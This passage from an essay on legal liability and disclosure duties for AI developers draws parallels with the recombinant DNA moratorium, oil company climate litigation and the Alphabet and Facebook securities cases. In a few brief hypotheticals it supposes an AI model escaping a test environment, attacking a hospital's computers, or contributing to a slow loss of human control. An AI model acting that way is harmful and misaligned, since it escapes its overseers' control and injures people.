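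The plan depends on smaller accidents coming first, so it does nothing if the first serious accident is also the last. If the system had a 10% chance of causing an accident that ended in a lawsuit, the court would have to award $810 billion for the developer's expected liability to be $81 billion. Awards of that size could bankrupt many developers and bring back the problem the awards were meant to solve.

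Weil also needs to know where uninsurable harm begins. He understands that insurance policies now usually pay at most about $10 billion, enough to cover roughly 1,000 deaths. He would start with a low threshold and let developers raise it by proving they could buy more coverage.

Existing law is an obstacle to Weil's formula for punitive damages. Such damages generally require malice or recklessness, and a developer can run a grave risk without either. The Constitution also limits the amount. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court threw out a jury's award of $145 million in punitive damages against an insurer, where compensation was $1 million. The Court said that few awards more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If an AI accident did $10 million of harm, that guideline would allow about $90 million in punitive damages, while Weil's formula would require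 at least $81 billion.

*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) may be a more serious obstacle. An Oregon jury had awarded a smoker's widow $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court held that a jury may not punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, though it may consider the danger to others when it judges how reprehensible the conduct was. The Court also said that the potential harm it had allowed for in earlier cases was harm to the plaintiff. Nearly all of Weil's damages would be for potential harm to people other than the plaintiff.

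Weil acknowledges these limits and presents his plan as a change to current law. A jury would put a dollar value on the risk that this developer took with this system, based on what the developer should have known at the time. A court might distinguish this from *Williams*, where other smokers could bring their own claims, because nobody can sue over an extinction. A legislature could also write the formula into a statute. That would give developers fair warning, one of the Court's concerns about very large awards, but a statute cannot override the Constitution. The full plan would probably require the Supreme Court to change its position.

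Filan asked whether juries could do the calculation. Weil replied that juries only have to be roughly right on average, since developers respond to what they expect to pay. He stressed that the jury would not be deciding how likely AI is to end humanity. An estimate like Amodei's 25% would therefore be of limited use to a plaintiff.

### Strict liability for AI developers

Under long-standing common law, a company that carries on an abnormally dangerous activity, such as blasting, is strictly liable for the harm it causes, even if it was careful. One mark of such an activity is a high risk of grave harm that reasonable care cannot eliminate. AI executives have described their work in much those terms, so their warnings would help a plaintiff argue that the rule applies. But Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway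 AI* that under current law, courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful.

Supporters of strict liability have therefore turned to legislatures. A bill introduced in Rhode Island in 2025 would make developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who were not using the system, the bystanders whom a duty to warn does not reach. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a model bill for any state to adopt, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). It covers developers that train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They would be strictly liable if a model

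- killed at least 100 people,
- seriously injured at least 500,
- significantly disrupted critical infrastructure, or
- did more than $1 billion of property damage.

Under the bill, a developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted on its own. If several frontier developers had contributed to a model, a victim could recover full damages from any one of them. A developer that let others download its model would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes. Contracts that require customers to pay the developer's damages would be void.

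The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only a few labs have access to the evidence. Strict liability solves that problem, but it doesn't help when the developer cannot pay, and the model bill doesn't require insurance or create a shared fund. The $1.75 trillion developer in the example above would still expect to pay at most $17.5 billion. The bill also adds nothing to the damages for an accident that kills 20 people but could have killed millions, which is the kind of case Weil wants to use.

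OpenAI has supported a bill that would do almost the reverse. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reported in April that Illinois's SB 3444 would protect developers from some lawsuits over disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of property damage. To qualify, a developer must not have caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly, and must publish safety and transparency reports. The nuclear industry had to do more for its protection, since operators had to obtain a license, buy insurance and give up their legal defenses. If the bill became law, an executive's warnings could hurt the developer by helping a plaintiff argue that it had been reckless.

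Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, suggest a bargain closer to the nuclear one, in which a liability cap could persuade AI developers to accept rigorous safety standards and certification by a federal body. They acknowledge that the cap would not limit the harm itself. They also note that nuclear operators remain liable for what intruders do if security was inadequate, and argue that AI developers should likewise be liable for misuse of their systems.

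### The Berg letter

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists have joined from different sources. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into bacteria that live in the human gut. The virus causes tumors in rodents, and other scientists feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had found a fairly easy way to copy foreign DNA in bacteria, which made similar experiments possible in many more laboratories.

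In July 1974, Berg, Boyer, Cohen and eight colleagues published a letter in leading journals. They asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses. They conceded that the danger was potential, not demonstrated, and that the pause would delay worthwhile research.

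Unlike the executives who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, the biologists named specific experiments and stopped doing them. Several of these biologists were leaders in the field and had the most to lose from waiting. The pause was imperfect evidence of sincerity, because a scientist who privately thought the danger imaginary would have given up the same months of work, but it required a much greater sacrifice than signing a statement.

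About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should come next. Many wanted to get back to work, and they argued for days about which experiments were dangerous. On the third evening, lawyers told them that they and their universities could face large damages if somebody fell ill. The next morning, the participants agreed to resume most experiments under precautions matched to the estimated risk, and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, had promoted one of the main precautions, using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

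The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment and banned some experiments. A university that broke the rules could lose its federal money. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost research grants after the NIH penalized him in 1981 for trying gene therapy on two patients abroad without his university's approval.

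### Why restraint held, and what money changed

There were no reports of scientists breaking the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments. The moratorium was limited, covering a few kinds of experiment and lasting only months. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and their leaders knew one another and reviewed one another's papers. Most depended on the same few public funders. Because their rivals were also waiting, nobody expected to fall behind by complying. Scientists also feared that politicians would write harsher rules if they did not write their own. AI developers answer to investors instead of a common funder, and a pause could cost them billions of dollars in sales.

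Boyer, who had signed the letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, two months before the NIH issued its guidelines. As a private company, Genentech did not have to follow them, but it said it would. By 1978 it was racing a Harvard team to produce human insulin in bacteria. The Harvard scientists wanted to use natural human DNA, for which the guidelines required the strictest containment, so they took their work to a British military laboratory. Genentech won the race using DNA that chemists had synthesized, which was subject to much lighter rules.

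In 1977, scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to copy the rat insulin gene, used bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified as safe. They said they destroyed the material when they learned of the problem, and a Senate subcommittee questioned them about it.

Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have extended the NIH guidelines to private companies, but many scientists lobbied against them and none passed. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some experiments at Harvard and MIT in 1976. The following year it made the guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including companies, so the scientists' public warning had led to a law that they could not set aside.

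The NIH relaxed its guidelines in 1978 and several times afterwards. Companies and universities wanted this, and the evidence also supported it. Experiments had shown that the weakened bacteria were safer than people had feared, and nobody had fallen ill. It is hard to tell how much each influenced the NIH. Genentech sold shares to the public in October 1980 at $35, and within an hour they were trading as high as $88. That year the NIH set up a scheme for companies to submit their plans in confidence and follow the guidelines voluntarily, but it had no grant to withdraw from a company that refused.

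## Oil companies and climate change

ExxonMobil, Chevron and the other big Western oil companies now accept that burning their products warms the planet. Exxon's scientists were forecasting substantial warming by the late 1970s, but its chief executives publicly disputed the science until at least the early 2010s. The companies have since conceded the harm, even in court, while continuing to produce oil and gas on a huge scale. Leading AI developers publicly voiced their fears much earlier, so the oil companies' recent years are a closer parallel than their decades of denial.

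### Testing Exxon's forecasts

In 2015 journalists uncovered memos, dating back to 1977, in which Exxon scientists warned their managers about "potentially catastrophic" warming. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes tested how accurate the company's forecasts were. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers for projections that gave both a future temperature path and the greenhouse gas levels it was based on. They found 16, in seven internal memos and five published papers dating from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists produced 12 of the projections with their own models, usually with academics, and took the other four from outside research.

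The researchers compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, in most cases up to 2019. Their first test was simply warming per decade. That test is unfair to a model that got the climate right but guessed wrong about how much fuel the world would burn, so the second test adjusts for the greenhouse gases each model assumed. It uses *radiative forcing* (F), the extra energy that the gases trap, in watts per square meter, and asks how much warming (T) the model implies for a doubling of carbon dioxide:

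implied warming per doubling = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF, where ΔF = 5.35 × ln(new CO₂ level / old CO₂ level).

Suppose one model projected 0.6°C of warming as carbon dioxide rose from 340 to 410 parts per million, and another projected 0.9°C for a rise from 340 to 450. ΔF is about 1.0 in the first case and 1.5 in the second, so both models imply 2.2°C of warming per doubling of carbon dioxide. Their projections differ because they assume different levels of fuel use.

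A projection passed a test if it differed from the observations by no more than the statistical uncertainty. Ten of the 16 passed the first test and 12 passed the second. The paper gives a range of 63% to 83%, with a higher upper figure because it sometimes counts graphs instead of scenarios. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C for 18 academic and government projections. Four of the six that failed the first test had predicted too little warming, so the company's scientists were not being alarmist.

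Vague forecasts pass a test like this more easily, and the two graphs that failed the first test were among only three sources without uncertainty ranges. Supran and colleagues therefore also calculated a skill score, which compares a projection's errors with those of a forecast of no warming. A perfect forecast scores 100%; the company's projections averaged 67% and the independent ones 69%. Supran and Oreskes have advised on some of the lawsuits against oil companies, and the Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for the study, but anyone can repeat the comparison from public documents.

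In public the company sounded much less sure. In 1988 an internal memo proposed that Exxon "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists could not yet confirm that fossil fuels had caused significant warming. His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that the models were too poor to show how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450. In 1982 Exxon had projected a difference of 1.3°C.

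ExxonMobil can argue that it never hid its research, because five of the twelve documents were in the open scientific literature. The stronger accusation is that its executives made public statements that its scientists' work contradicted. The lawyers suing oil companies rely heavily on claims of deception, as lawyers did in the tobacco cases.

### Chevron accepts the science

In September 2017, Oakland and San Francisco sued BP, Chevron, ConocoPhillips, ExxonMobil and Shell for public nuisance, seeking billions of dollars for sea walls and other defenses against rising water. Judge William Alsup asked both sides to teach him the science. In court on March 21, 2018, Chevron's lawyer accepted the conclusions of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

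Three months later Alsup dismissed the case. "The issue is not over science," he wrote in the *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaints* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2018). All parties agreed that fossil fuels had warmed the planet and raised the sea, and would eventually bring seawater into both cities. He had to decide whether the law required these five producers to pay.

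Chevron gave up very little by conceding the science. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a case at the start, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so the cities' scientific claims would have been accepted at that stage anyway. Geiling (2020) reasonably saw climate lawsuits as beginning to weaken the industry's denial, but a company that expects to win on the law can concede the facts at little risk.

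Alsup found the cities' theory "breathtaking" in scope. It would have imposed liability on anyone who had sold fossil fuels anywhere while knowing that the fuels contributed to warming. The cities had also accused the companies of promoting phony science, but at the hearing their lawyer called this only a "plus factor". Alsup thought the lawyer was trying to avoid free-speech problems, because American law strongly protects statements meant to influence public policy. The same protection could make it hard to sue an AI executive for what he told Congress, though a plaintiff might still use his testimony to show what he knew.

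A nuisance has to be unreasonable, and courts normally decide that by weighing the activity's harm against its usefulness. Alsup asked whether it was fair to blame the suppliers when everyone had demanded the fuel and benefited from it. He left that question open and decided the case on the separation of powers. The Supreme Court had already held that the Clean Air Act, which lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate emissions, rules out nuisance claims against domestic emitters under federal judge-made law. The cities' claims also covered fuel burned abroad, which Alsup thought Congress and diplomats should deal with.

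He also objected in a footnote that the cities had not yet built the walls, and compared paying them now to "walking to the pay window before the race is over". If the cities later incurred the cost, the companies would still be in business and able to pay. After a catastrophe, an AI developer might no longer be in business or able to pay.

The dismissal did not last. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected Alsup's reason for keeping the cases in federal court, and the Climate Litigation Database records that it refused to reconsider that August. Alsup sent the cases back to California's state courts in 2022, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that decision in 2023. His order therefore no longer decides the cities' claims, though companies still make most of the arguments in it. Another judge in the same federal court had sent similar suits back to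 state court in March 2018. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond warned in *Judge Becomes Student in Climate Change Lawsuit “Tutorial” and Other Recent Updates* (2018) that federal wins might prove "pyrrhic" for the companies if they left state claims open.

### New York's case for the investors

New York's attorney general avoided most of these problems by suing ExxonMobil in October 2018 for allegedly misleading investors about how it planned for the cost of future climate regulation. The suit did not ask the court to decide who should pay for climate change.

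ExxonMobil had told investors that it used a *proxy cost* of carbon, an assumed price on emissions, to account for future climate policies. In developed countries this price rose to as much as $80 a ton by 2040. The state said the company's planners often used lower figures or none when evaluating particular projects, which made the projects look safer than they would have at the price investors were told about. The state sought between $476 million and $1.6 billion for shareholders.

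The main claim was under the Martin Act, New York's securities fraud law, which is unusually favorable to the state. The attorney general had to prove that a statement by ExxonMobil was misleading and material, but not that the company intended to deceive anyone or that any investor had relied on its statements. At the end of the trial, the state dropped two other fraud claims that required it to prove more.

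Justice Barry Ostrager ruled for ExxonMobil on December 10, 2019. He found that the company used the proxy cost to forecast global energy demand and the other figures to estimate what a specific project would have to pay, and that it had not told investors the two were the same. The state produced no investor who claimed to have been misled, and its experts did not persuade him that the disclosures had inflated the share price. He also doubted that a reasonable investor would act on speculative costs for unidentified projects two or three decades away.

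ExxonMobil did not dispute that its operations produce greenhouse gases or that these contribute to climate change. The acknowledgement was irrelevant to the outcome because, as Ostrager put it, "this is a securities fraud case, not a climate change case".

His reasoning about distant costs would help an AI developer whose investors complained about a catastrophe that might happen in the 2040s. It would help much less if the developer had misdescribed a safety test it ran last month.

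### *Suncor v. Boulder County*

Most of the current suits argue both that the companies caused harm and that they lied about it. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and the Canadian company Suncor in April 2018 to make them share the cost of dealing with heat waves, wildfires, droughts and floods. Their claims include nuisance, trespass, conspiracy and violation of Colorado's consumer protection law.

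In May 2025 Colorado's highest court voted 5–2 to let the case go ahead. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed in February 2026 to review that decision. It had turned down five earlier petitions from oil companies on the issue, according to Drilled, a climate news outlet. Columbia Law School's *Supreme Court Agrees to Hear Fossil Fuel Companies Appeal* (2026) reports more than 30 pending climate suits by states, tribes and local governments against energy companies. None had reached trial by August 2026, according to Inside Climate News' *Boulder, Colorado, and Big Oil Prepare for High-Stakes Clash in Supreme Court*.

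The companies argue that federal law pre-empts state claims over the effects of emissions that cross state and national borders. They say that if Colorado courts can award billions of dollars for worldwide emissions, Colorado is in effect setting climate policy for everyone. The Washington Examiner's *Conservatives urge Supreme Court to quash lawsuit over climate change harms* reports that the Justice Department supports the companies. Colorado's judges rejected their argument because Boulder is seeking compensation, not limits on emissions. The companies reasonably reply that a large enough bill for damages also changes what a company does, which is the effect that supporters of liability for AI developers are counting on.

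In a guide to the case on Legal Planet, a blog by environmental law scholars, Alejandro Camacho of UCLA sets out the arguments for Boulder. The Clean Air Act contains clauses that preserve state law. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee*, the Supreme Court allowed punitive damages under state law against a nuclear company, although the federal government alone regulated nuclear safety. Camacho argues that the Clean Air Act should likewise leave room for state lawsuits. He also points out that the Act regulates emissions and doesn't address what companies tell the public.

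*Ouellette*, a water pollution case, may be the precedent that helps the companies most. The Court held that people injured by pollution from another state could sue, but only under the law of the state where the pollution started. If the same rule applies to the atmosphere, Colorado law could cover only a tiny part of the emissions that affect Boulder.

In September 2025, the federal government told the Supreme Court that the Clean Air Act blocks Boulder's claims. In February 2026, as Mondaq's *Supreme Court Grants Certiorari in Boulder Climate Case* recounts, the EPA repealed its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, which had been the basis for regulating them under the Act. The repeal makes it harder for the government to argue that Congress left the problem to the EPA, because the agency is giving up regulating those gases.

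The Supreme Court heard the case on October 5, 2026. Justice Samuel Alito, whose oil and gas investments had drawn objections, did not take part. Law360's *Justices Unsure Climate Lawsuits Are A Constitutional Matter* reported that the other justices seemed reluctant to hold that the Constitution forbids such suits, but that they questioned whether the suits could succeed. ABC News' *Justices divided over climate change case and liability for oil producers* (2026) described the justices as divided and looking for consensus. A 4–4 tie would leave Colorado's ruling in place without settling the question for other states. In *Climate Change and State Authority*, Beveridge & Diamond expects a decision before July 2027.

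The Court also asked whether it has the power to hear the case yet, since it normally reviews only final judgments from state courts and Boulder's case has barely begun. Camacho's five possible outcomes would have very different effects:

| Ruling | Boulder's suit | Similar suits |
|---|---|---|
| The Court has no power to hear the case yet | Continues in Colorado | Continue |
| Federal law blocks all state claims over cross-border emissions | Ends | Most or all end |
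| Colorado cannot apply its law to emitters in other states | Deception claims survive | Plaintiffs can concentrate on deception |
| Federal law does not block the claims | Moves on to the exchange of evidence | Continue |
| The Court decides only one of the companies' two main pre-emption arguments | Depends on which one | The other argument stays open |

The broadest ruling could also affect AI. Camacho warns that companies might cite it to argue that state courts cannot deal with other harms that cross borders and have many causes, and an AI catastrophe could easily be such a harm. Under the narrower ruling for the oil companies, a plaintiff would have to show that the company lied, a requirement that would help Anthropic more than ExxonMobil.

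Congress could end the suits whatever the Court decides. Republicans introduced bills in September 2026 to protect fossil fuel companies from climate litigation. Alsup thought legislators should settle the matter, but they may do so by giving the industry immunity and requiring nothing in return, which would be better terms than the nuclear companies received.

### Sharing the blame

If the suits survive, plaintiffs still have to connect particular companies to particular damage. Customers burned most of the companies' fuel. The five defendants in the Oakland case were among the world's largest producers, and the cities attributed to them just over 11% of the carbon dioxide and methane that people had added to the atmosphere since the Industrial Revolution.

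Suppose a city builds a sea wall for $1 billion. Under the rule that made each asbestos company liable for all of Clarence Borel's injury, the city could collect the full amount from any one of the five oil companies, however small that company's share of emissions. That looks unfair to the companies. If a court instead divided the cost by emissions, the five together would owe about $110 million, and the city would have to find the other $890 million elsewhere.

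Climate science is helping plaintiffs link extreme weather to climate change. In a brief supporting Boulder, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, cites a recent National Academies report on how well scientists can make that link. But scientists can't measure the effect of the companies' deception. A plaintiff who relies on the deception may have to show how much less oil people would have burned if the companies had been honest, and drivers still had to get to work after global warming became common knowledge.

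Plaintiffs may find it easier to identify the responsible AI developer than the responsible oil company. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and if one model attacks a hospital's computers, its developer's logs might show what happened. Harm that builds up gradually from many companies' systems, such as a slow loss of human control, would be much more like climate change.

### Disclosure and what companies do

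Companies also describe climate risk in reports to investors, and researchers have measured the effects of mandatory climate disclosure. In 2013 the United Kingdom began requiring listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compares changes in these companies' emissions with changes at similar European companies that faced no such rule. The British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others, without a significant fall in gross profit margins. The comparison is fairly convincing because industrial plants in both groups already reported emissions under the European carbon market, so better measurement cannot explain the difference.

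Companies can get around a reporting rule that covers only some of their operations. The US government requires large industrial sites, including power plants, to report their emissions, and it publishes the figures. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) found that power plants in the program cut their emissions per unit of electricity by 7%, but that companies that also owned plants outside the program moved some of their emissions to those plants. AI developers might similarly shift risky work to models they use internally if they had to report incidents only for models they sell to the public.

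Evidence on the cost of capital, the return investors demand for providing money, is weaker. *Firm-Value Effects of Carbon Emissions and Carbon Disclosures* (Matsumura, Prakash and Vera-Muñoz, 2014) studied large American companies from 2006 to 2008. Each additional thousand tons of emissions was associated with about $212,000 less in company value, but companies that disclosed their emissions were worth about $2.3 billion more, at the median, than comparable companies that did not. Investors seemed to dislike both emissions and failure to disclose them. But disclosure was voluntary, and better-run companies may have been more willing to disclose.

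Bolton and Kacperczyk's *Do investors care about carbon risk?* (2021) found that shares in companies with higher emissions earned higher returns, consistent with investors wanting compensation for the risk. A company one standard deviation above the average in direct emissions returned nearly two percentage points more a year. Aswani, Raghunandan and Rajgopal's *Are Carbon Emissions Associated with Stock Returns?* (2024) disputed this, finding that the pattern came from emissions estimated by data vendors and disappeared when using only figures that companies had disclosed. It therefore remains unclear whether admitting a climate risk makes it noticeably more expensive for a company to raise money.

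The studies that found changes in conduct looked at figures that companies had to disclose and outsiders could compare. General statements about climate risk have a worse record. *Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking* (Bingler, Kraus and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to analyze the reports of companies that had endorsed an international standard for climate disclosure. It concluded that the endorsements were mostly cheap talk and that the companies tended to report the less important information. *The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell* (Li, Trencher and Asuka, 2022) compared what the four companies said between 2009 and 2020 with what they did. The companies increasingly talked about climate and clean energy, but their businesses still depended on fossil fuels and they spent little on alternatives.

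In 2020 BP went further than most oil companies by setting a target to cut its oil and gas production by 40% by 2030. It reduced the target to 25% in 2023, after oil prices had risen, and dropped it in 2025.

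## Alphabet and Facebook: risk factors about events that had already happened

BP could drop its production target because the target was voluntary. But companies that sell shares to the American public are legally required to publish risk factors, which explain what could make the investment lose value, and investors can sue if they are misleading. In 2018 Alphabet, Google's parent company, warned shareholders that a security failure could hurt its business, although Google had already discovered a serious one. Alphabet later paid shareholders $350 million. Facebook's shareholders sued over a similar warning, and in 2026 a judge again let their case go ahead.

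### What companies must tell investors

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, requires companies to discuss the material factors that make their shares speculative or risky. It applies to prospectuses and, since 2005, to annual reports on Form 10-K. The SEC discourages companies from listing generic risks that any company could face, and requires those that do to put them at the end under a separate heading. Companies must also update their risk factors in quarterly reports if there are material changes, a requirement the lawyer John Jenkins (2021) stresses in his comments on the Alphabet case.

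Investors who think a company misled them mostly rely on two laws.

| | Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 | Rule 10b-5 under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | The registration statement, which includes the prospectus | Any statement connected with buying or selling shares |
| Who can sue | People who bought shares issued under that registration statement | People who bought or sold shares and lost money because of the deception |
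| Intent to deceive | Not needed | Needed, though extreme recklessness is enough |
| Leaving out a material fact | Wrong if a rule required the fact, or if the omission makes a statement misleading | Wrong only if the omission makes a statement misleading |

Section 11 is the harsher law. The company has almost no defense if its prospectus was materially wrong, but directors and underwriters can avoid liability by proving they investigated with reasonable care. If a company sells shares at $50 and they trade at $35 when an investor sues, the investor can recover up to $15 a share, minus any part of the fall that the company proves had another cause.

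Under Rule 10b-5, an investor also has to show that they relied on the deception and that it caused their loss. Proving what the company's leaders knew is usually the hardest part. Congress made this harder in 1995 by requiring investors to set out specific facts when they sue, normally before the company has to hand over any documents. Those facts must make deliberate or reckless deception at least as plausible as an innocent explanation.

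### Protection for forecasts

Risk factors also protect the companies that write them. Under a *safe harbor* that Congress created in 1995, a company is not liable for a forecast if it labels the statement as a forecast and adds meaningful cautionary statements about what could go wrong. It is also protected if the investor can't prove that whoever made the forecast actually knew it was false. Suppose a company predicts sales of $10 billion and warns that losing its largest customer would reduce them. If the customer leaves the following month, the safe harbor protects the forecast. If the customer had already left when the company gave the warning, the warning would misdescribe the present, and the safe harbor does not cover statements of present fact.

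Congress excluded initial public offerings from the safe harbor, but companies making them can still rely on an older, judge-made doctrine called *bespeaks caution*. Under this doctrine, a sufficiently specific warning can stop a forecast from being misleading. In 1993 the Third Circuit applied it to bonds for Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. The prospectus stated a belief that the casino would earn enough to repay its debts, but gave detailed reasons why it might not.

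This doctrine also doesn't excuse hiding what has already gone wrong. A federal judge in New York wrote in 1996 that the doctrine would not protect someone who warns a fellow hiker about a possible ditch while knowing that the Grand Canyon is a foot away.

### Google's three-year bug

In the spring of 2018, Google's investigators found a flaw in its social network, Google+. Since 2015, the flaw had let outside developers collect profile data that users had marked private, such as email addresses and birth dates. Google estimated that the flaw had exposed the data of hundreds of thousands of people, but it could not be sure because it had detailed logs for only the previous two weeks. The investigators also found other weaknesses that made further leaks likely.

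According to the shareholders' complaint, Google's legal and policy staff wrote a memo in April warning that disclosure would attract regulators and almost guarantee that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, would have to testify before Congress. Facebook was facing its own privacy scandal at the time. The complaint alleges that Pichai approved a plan to keep the problems secret.

Alphabet's latest annual report had warned that a security breach might drive users away and bring "significant legal and financial exposure". On April 23, weeks after Google discovered the flaw, Alphabet told investors in a quarterly report that there had been "no material changes" to its risk factors. It repeated this in July. In October, The Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw and the decision to conceal it, and Google announced the same day that it would close Google+ to consumers.

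Rhode Island sued on behalf of a state pension fund that owned Alphabet shares. A trial judge dismissed the case, but in June 2021 the Ninth Circuit revived the claims about the two quarterly reports. In *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation*, Judge Sandra Ikuta (2021) explained for a unanimous panel that a warning about what "could" or "may" happen can mislead a reasonable investor if the company knows the event has already happened.

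Alphabet argued that Google had fixed the flaw before the April report, so there was nothing left to disclose. Ikuta replied that Google's business depended on trust, and that fixing the flaw did not undo three years of exposure that Google could not measure. An AI developer could face the same answer if one of its models escaped from a test environment and the developer improved its containment, then called the risk hypothetical.

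The court distinguished Alphabet's warning from one by Tesla, which had told investors it was already experiencing the kind of difficulties it warned about. It also upheld the dismissal of claims about ten other statements by Alphabet, Google and their staff. Under the Ninth Circuit's earlier decisions, vague assurances generally can't support a claim. Investors could check the two surviving sentences against what the company knew.

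In 2024 Google agreed to settle for $350 million. It denied wrongdoing and said it had found no evidence that anyone misused the data, according to BusinessWorld's *Google agrees to pay $350 million to settle shareholders’ data privacy lawsuit*. Because the case settled, no court decided whether Alphabet had committed fraud or how much the secrecy had cost investors. Alphabet's shares fell by about $76 in the three days after the newspaper report, but $53 of that came on October 10, when the American stock market fell sharply.

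### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

Facebook similarly warned in its annual report for 2016, filed in February 2017, that a failure to prevent improper access to user data "could result in the loss or misuse of such data", which could harm its business and reputation. It also warned that users' data "may be improperly accessed" if outside developers had poor security.

The shareholders allege that Facebook had known for more than a year that this had happened:

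- In September 2015, employees noticed that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm, was receiving vast amounts of user data.
- In November, Facebook paid Aleksandr Kogan, an academic who had helped the firm get the data, to give a presentation on what he had learned. About 250,000 people had taken his personality quiz, which had also collected data about their friends, more than 30 million people in all.
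- In December, a Facebook executive told the firm that it had broken Facebook's rules.
- In June 2016, Facebook learned that Kogan had shared more data than it had thought. Cambridge Analytica's chief executive refused to certify that the firm had deleted everything.

In March 2018, newspapers reported that copies of the data still existed. Facebook's shares lost nearly 18% of their value, or more than $100 billion, in the following week. They fell almost 19% in one day in July, after the company announced disappointing results.

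A Ninth Circuit majority followed the Alphabet decision in *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2023). It reasoned that Facebook had presented improper access to user data as only a possibility when it had already happened. The warning could be misleading even if Facebook did not know how badly the misuse would damage its reputation.

Judge Patrick Bumatay dissented on this point. He read the warnings as referring to damage to Facebook's business and reputation, which the shareholders had not shown existed in February 2017. He thought no reasonable investor would take them as a promise that nobody had ever misused the data, especially since The Guardian had reported much of the story in 2015. The majority pointed out that Facebook had answered The Guardian only by saying it was investigating. Bumatay's reading fits the first warning well but the second less well, because there Facebook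 described the improper access itself as something that might happen, and he had to rely on the heading and the next sentence to connect it to business harm.

Facebook argued that the safe harbor protected it because it had also disclosed past hacking and phishing. The majority found those disclosures too general because they did not mention the misuse that Facebook knew of. But the shareholders lost their claim over a spokesperson's statement in March 2017 that Facebook's investigation had found no sign of wrongdoing. They had shown only that the spokesperson should have known better, and carelessness is not enough for liability under Rule 10b-5.

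The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision and heard arguments in November 2024, but later that month dismissed the appeal as "improvidently granted", meaning it should not have taken the case. It gave no reasons, and the Ninth Circuit's ruling stands.

Back in the trial court, Facebook argued that nobody would try to deceive the public through risk factors buried in a long filing "drafted by lawyers". In the Northern District of California's *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2026), Judge Edward Davila replied that these filings exist to inform the market. He let the risk-factor claim proceed on the original misuse of the data, but not on Cambridge Analytica's later use of it, because the shareholders had not pursued that theory on appeal. Almost eight years after first suing, the shareholders had still not proved their allegations at trial.

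Regulators acted much faster. In July 2019 Facebook paid the SEC $100 million to settle charges, without admitting or denying them, that it had presented the misuse of data as hypothetical when it knew it had already happened. At the same time, the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion for violating a 2012 order by deceiving users about their privacy.

### Other courts and lawyers' responses

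The Ninth Circuit holds that a company can mislead investors by describing a danger as hypothetical when it knows the danger has materialized. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, took a different view in 2015, when it rejected a claim against Yum! Brands, the owner of KFC, over warnings about food safety. It reasoned that a warning about future harm generally gives investors no information about the present. Judge Ikuta expressly declined to follow that decision, which the Sixth Circuit had not published as binding precedent.

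The Third Circuit took a middle position in a 2017 case against Globus Medical, a maker of surgical implants. Globus had warned that losing a distributor could reduce its sales when it had already dropped one. The court held that the warning concerned lower sales, so the risk had materialized only if sales had already fallen. Bumatay read Facebook's warnings in much the same way.

When Alphabet asked the Supreme Court to hear its case, it claimed that six appeals courts were split over whether companies must include past events in their risk factors. Alphabet had an obvious interest in making the split look large. The Court declined the case in 2022. For most leading AI developers, the Ninth Circuit's view matters most because it covers California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based.

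Companies can obey the rule by telling investors what happened, but lawyers also suggested an easier response. Mondaq's *Derisking Your Risk Disclosures* advised companies to add a disclaimer that naming a risk does not imply it hasn't already occurred. A disclaimer that appears in every filing gives investors no information about which risks have materialized. It may not work well in court either, since the Ninth Circuit gave little weight to Facebook's general remarks about past hacking. The same article more sensibly advised companies not to claim that nothing has changed when something has.

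### Silence and opinions

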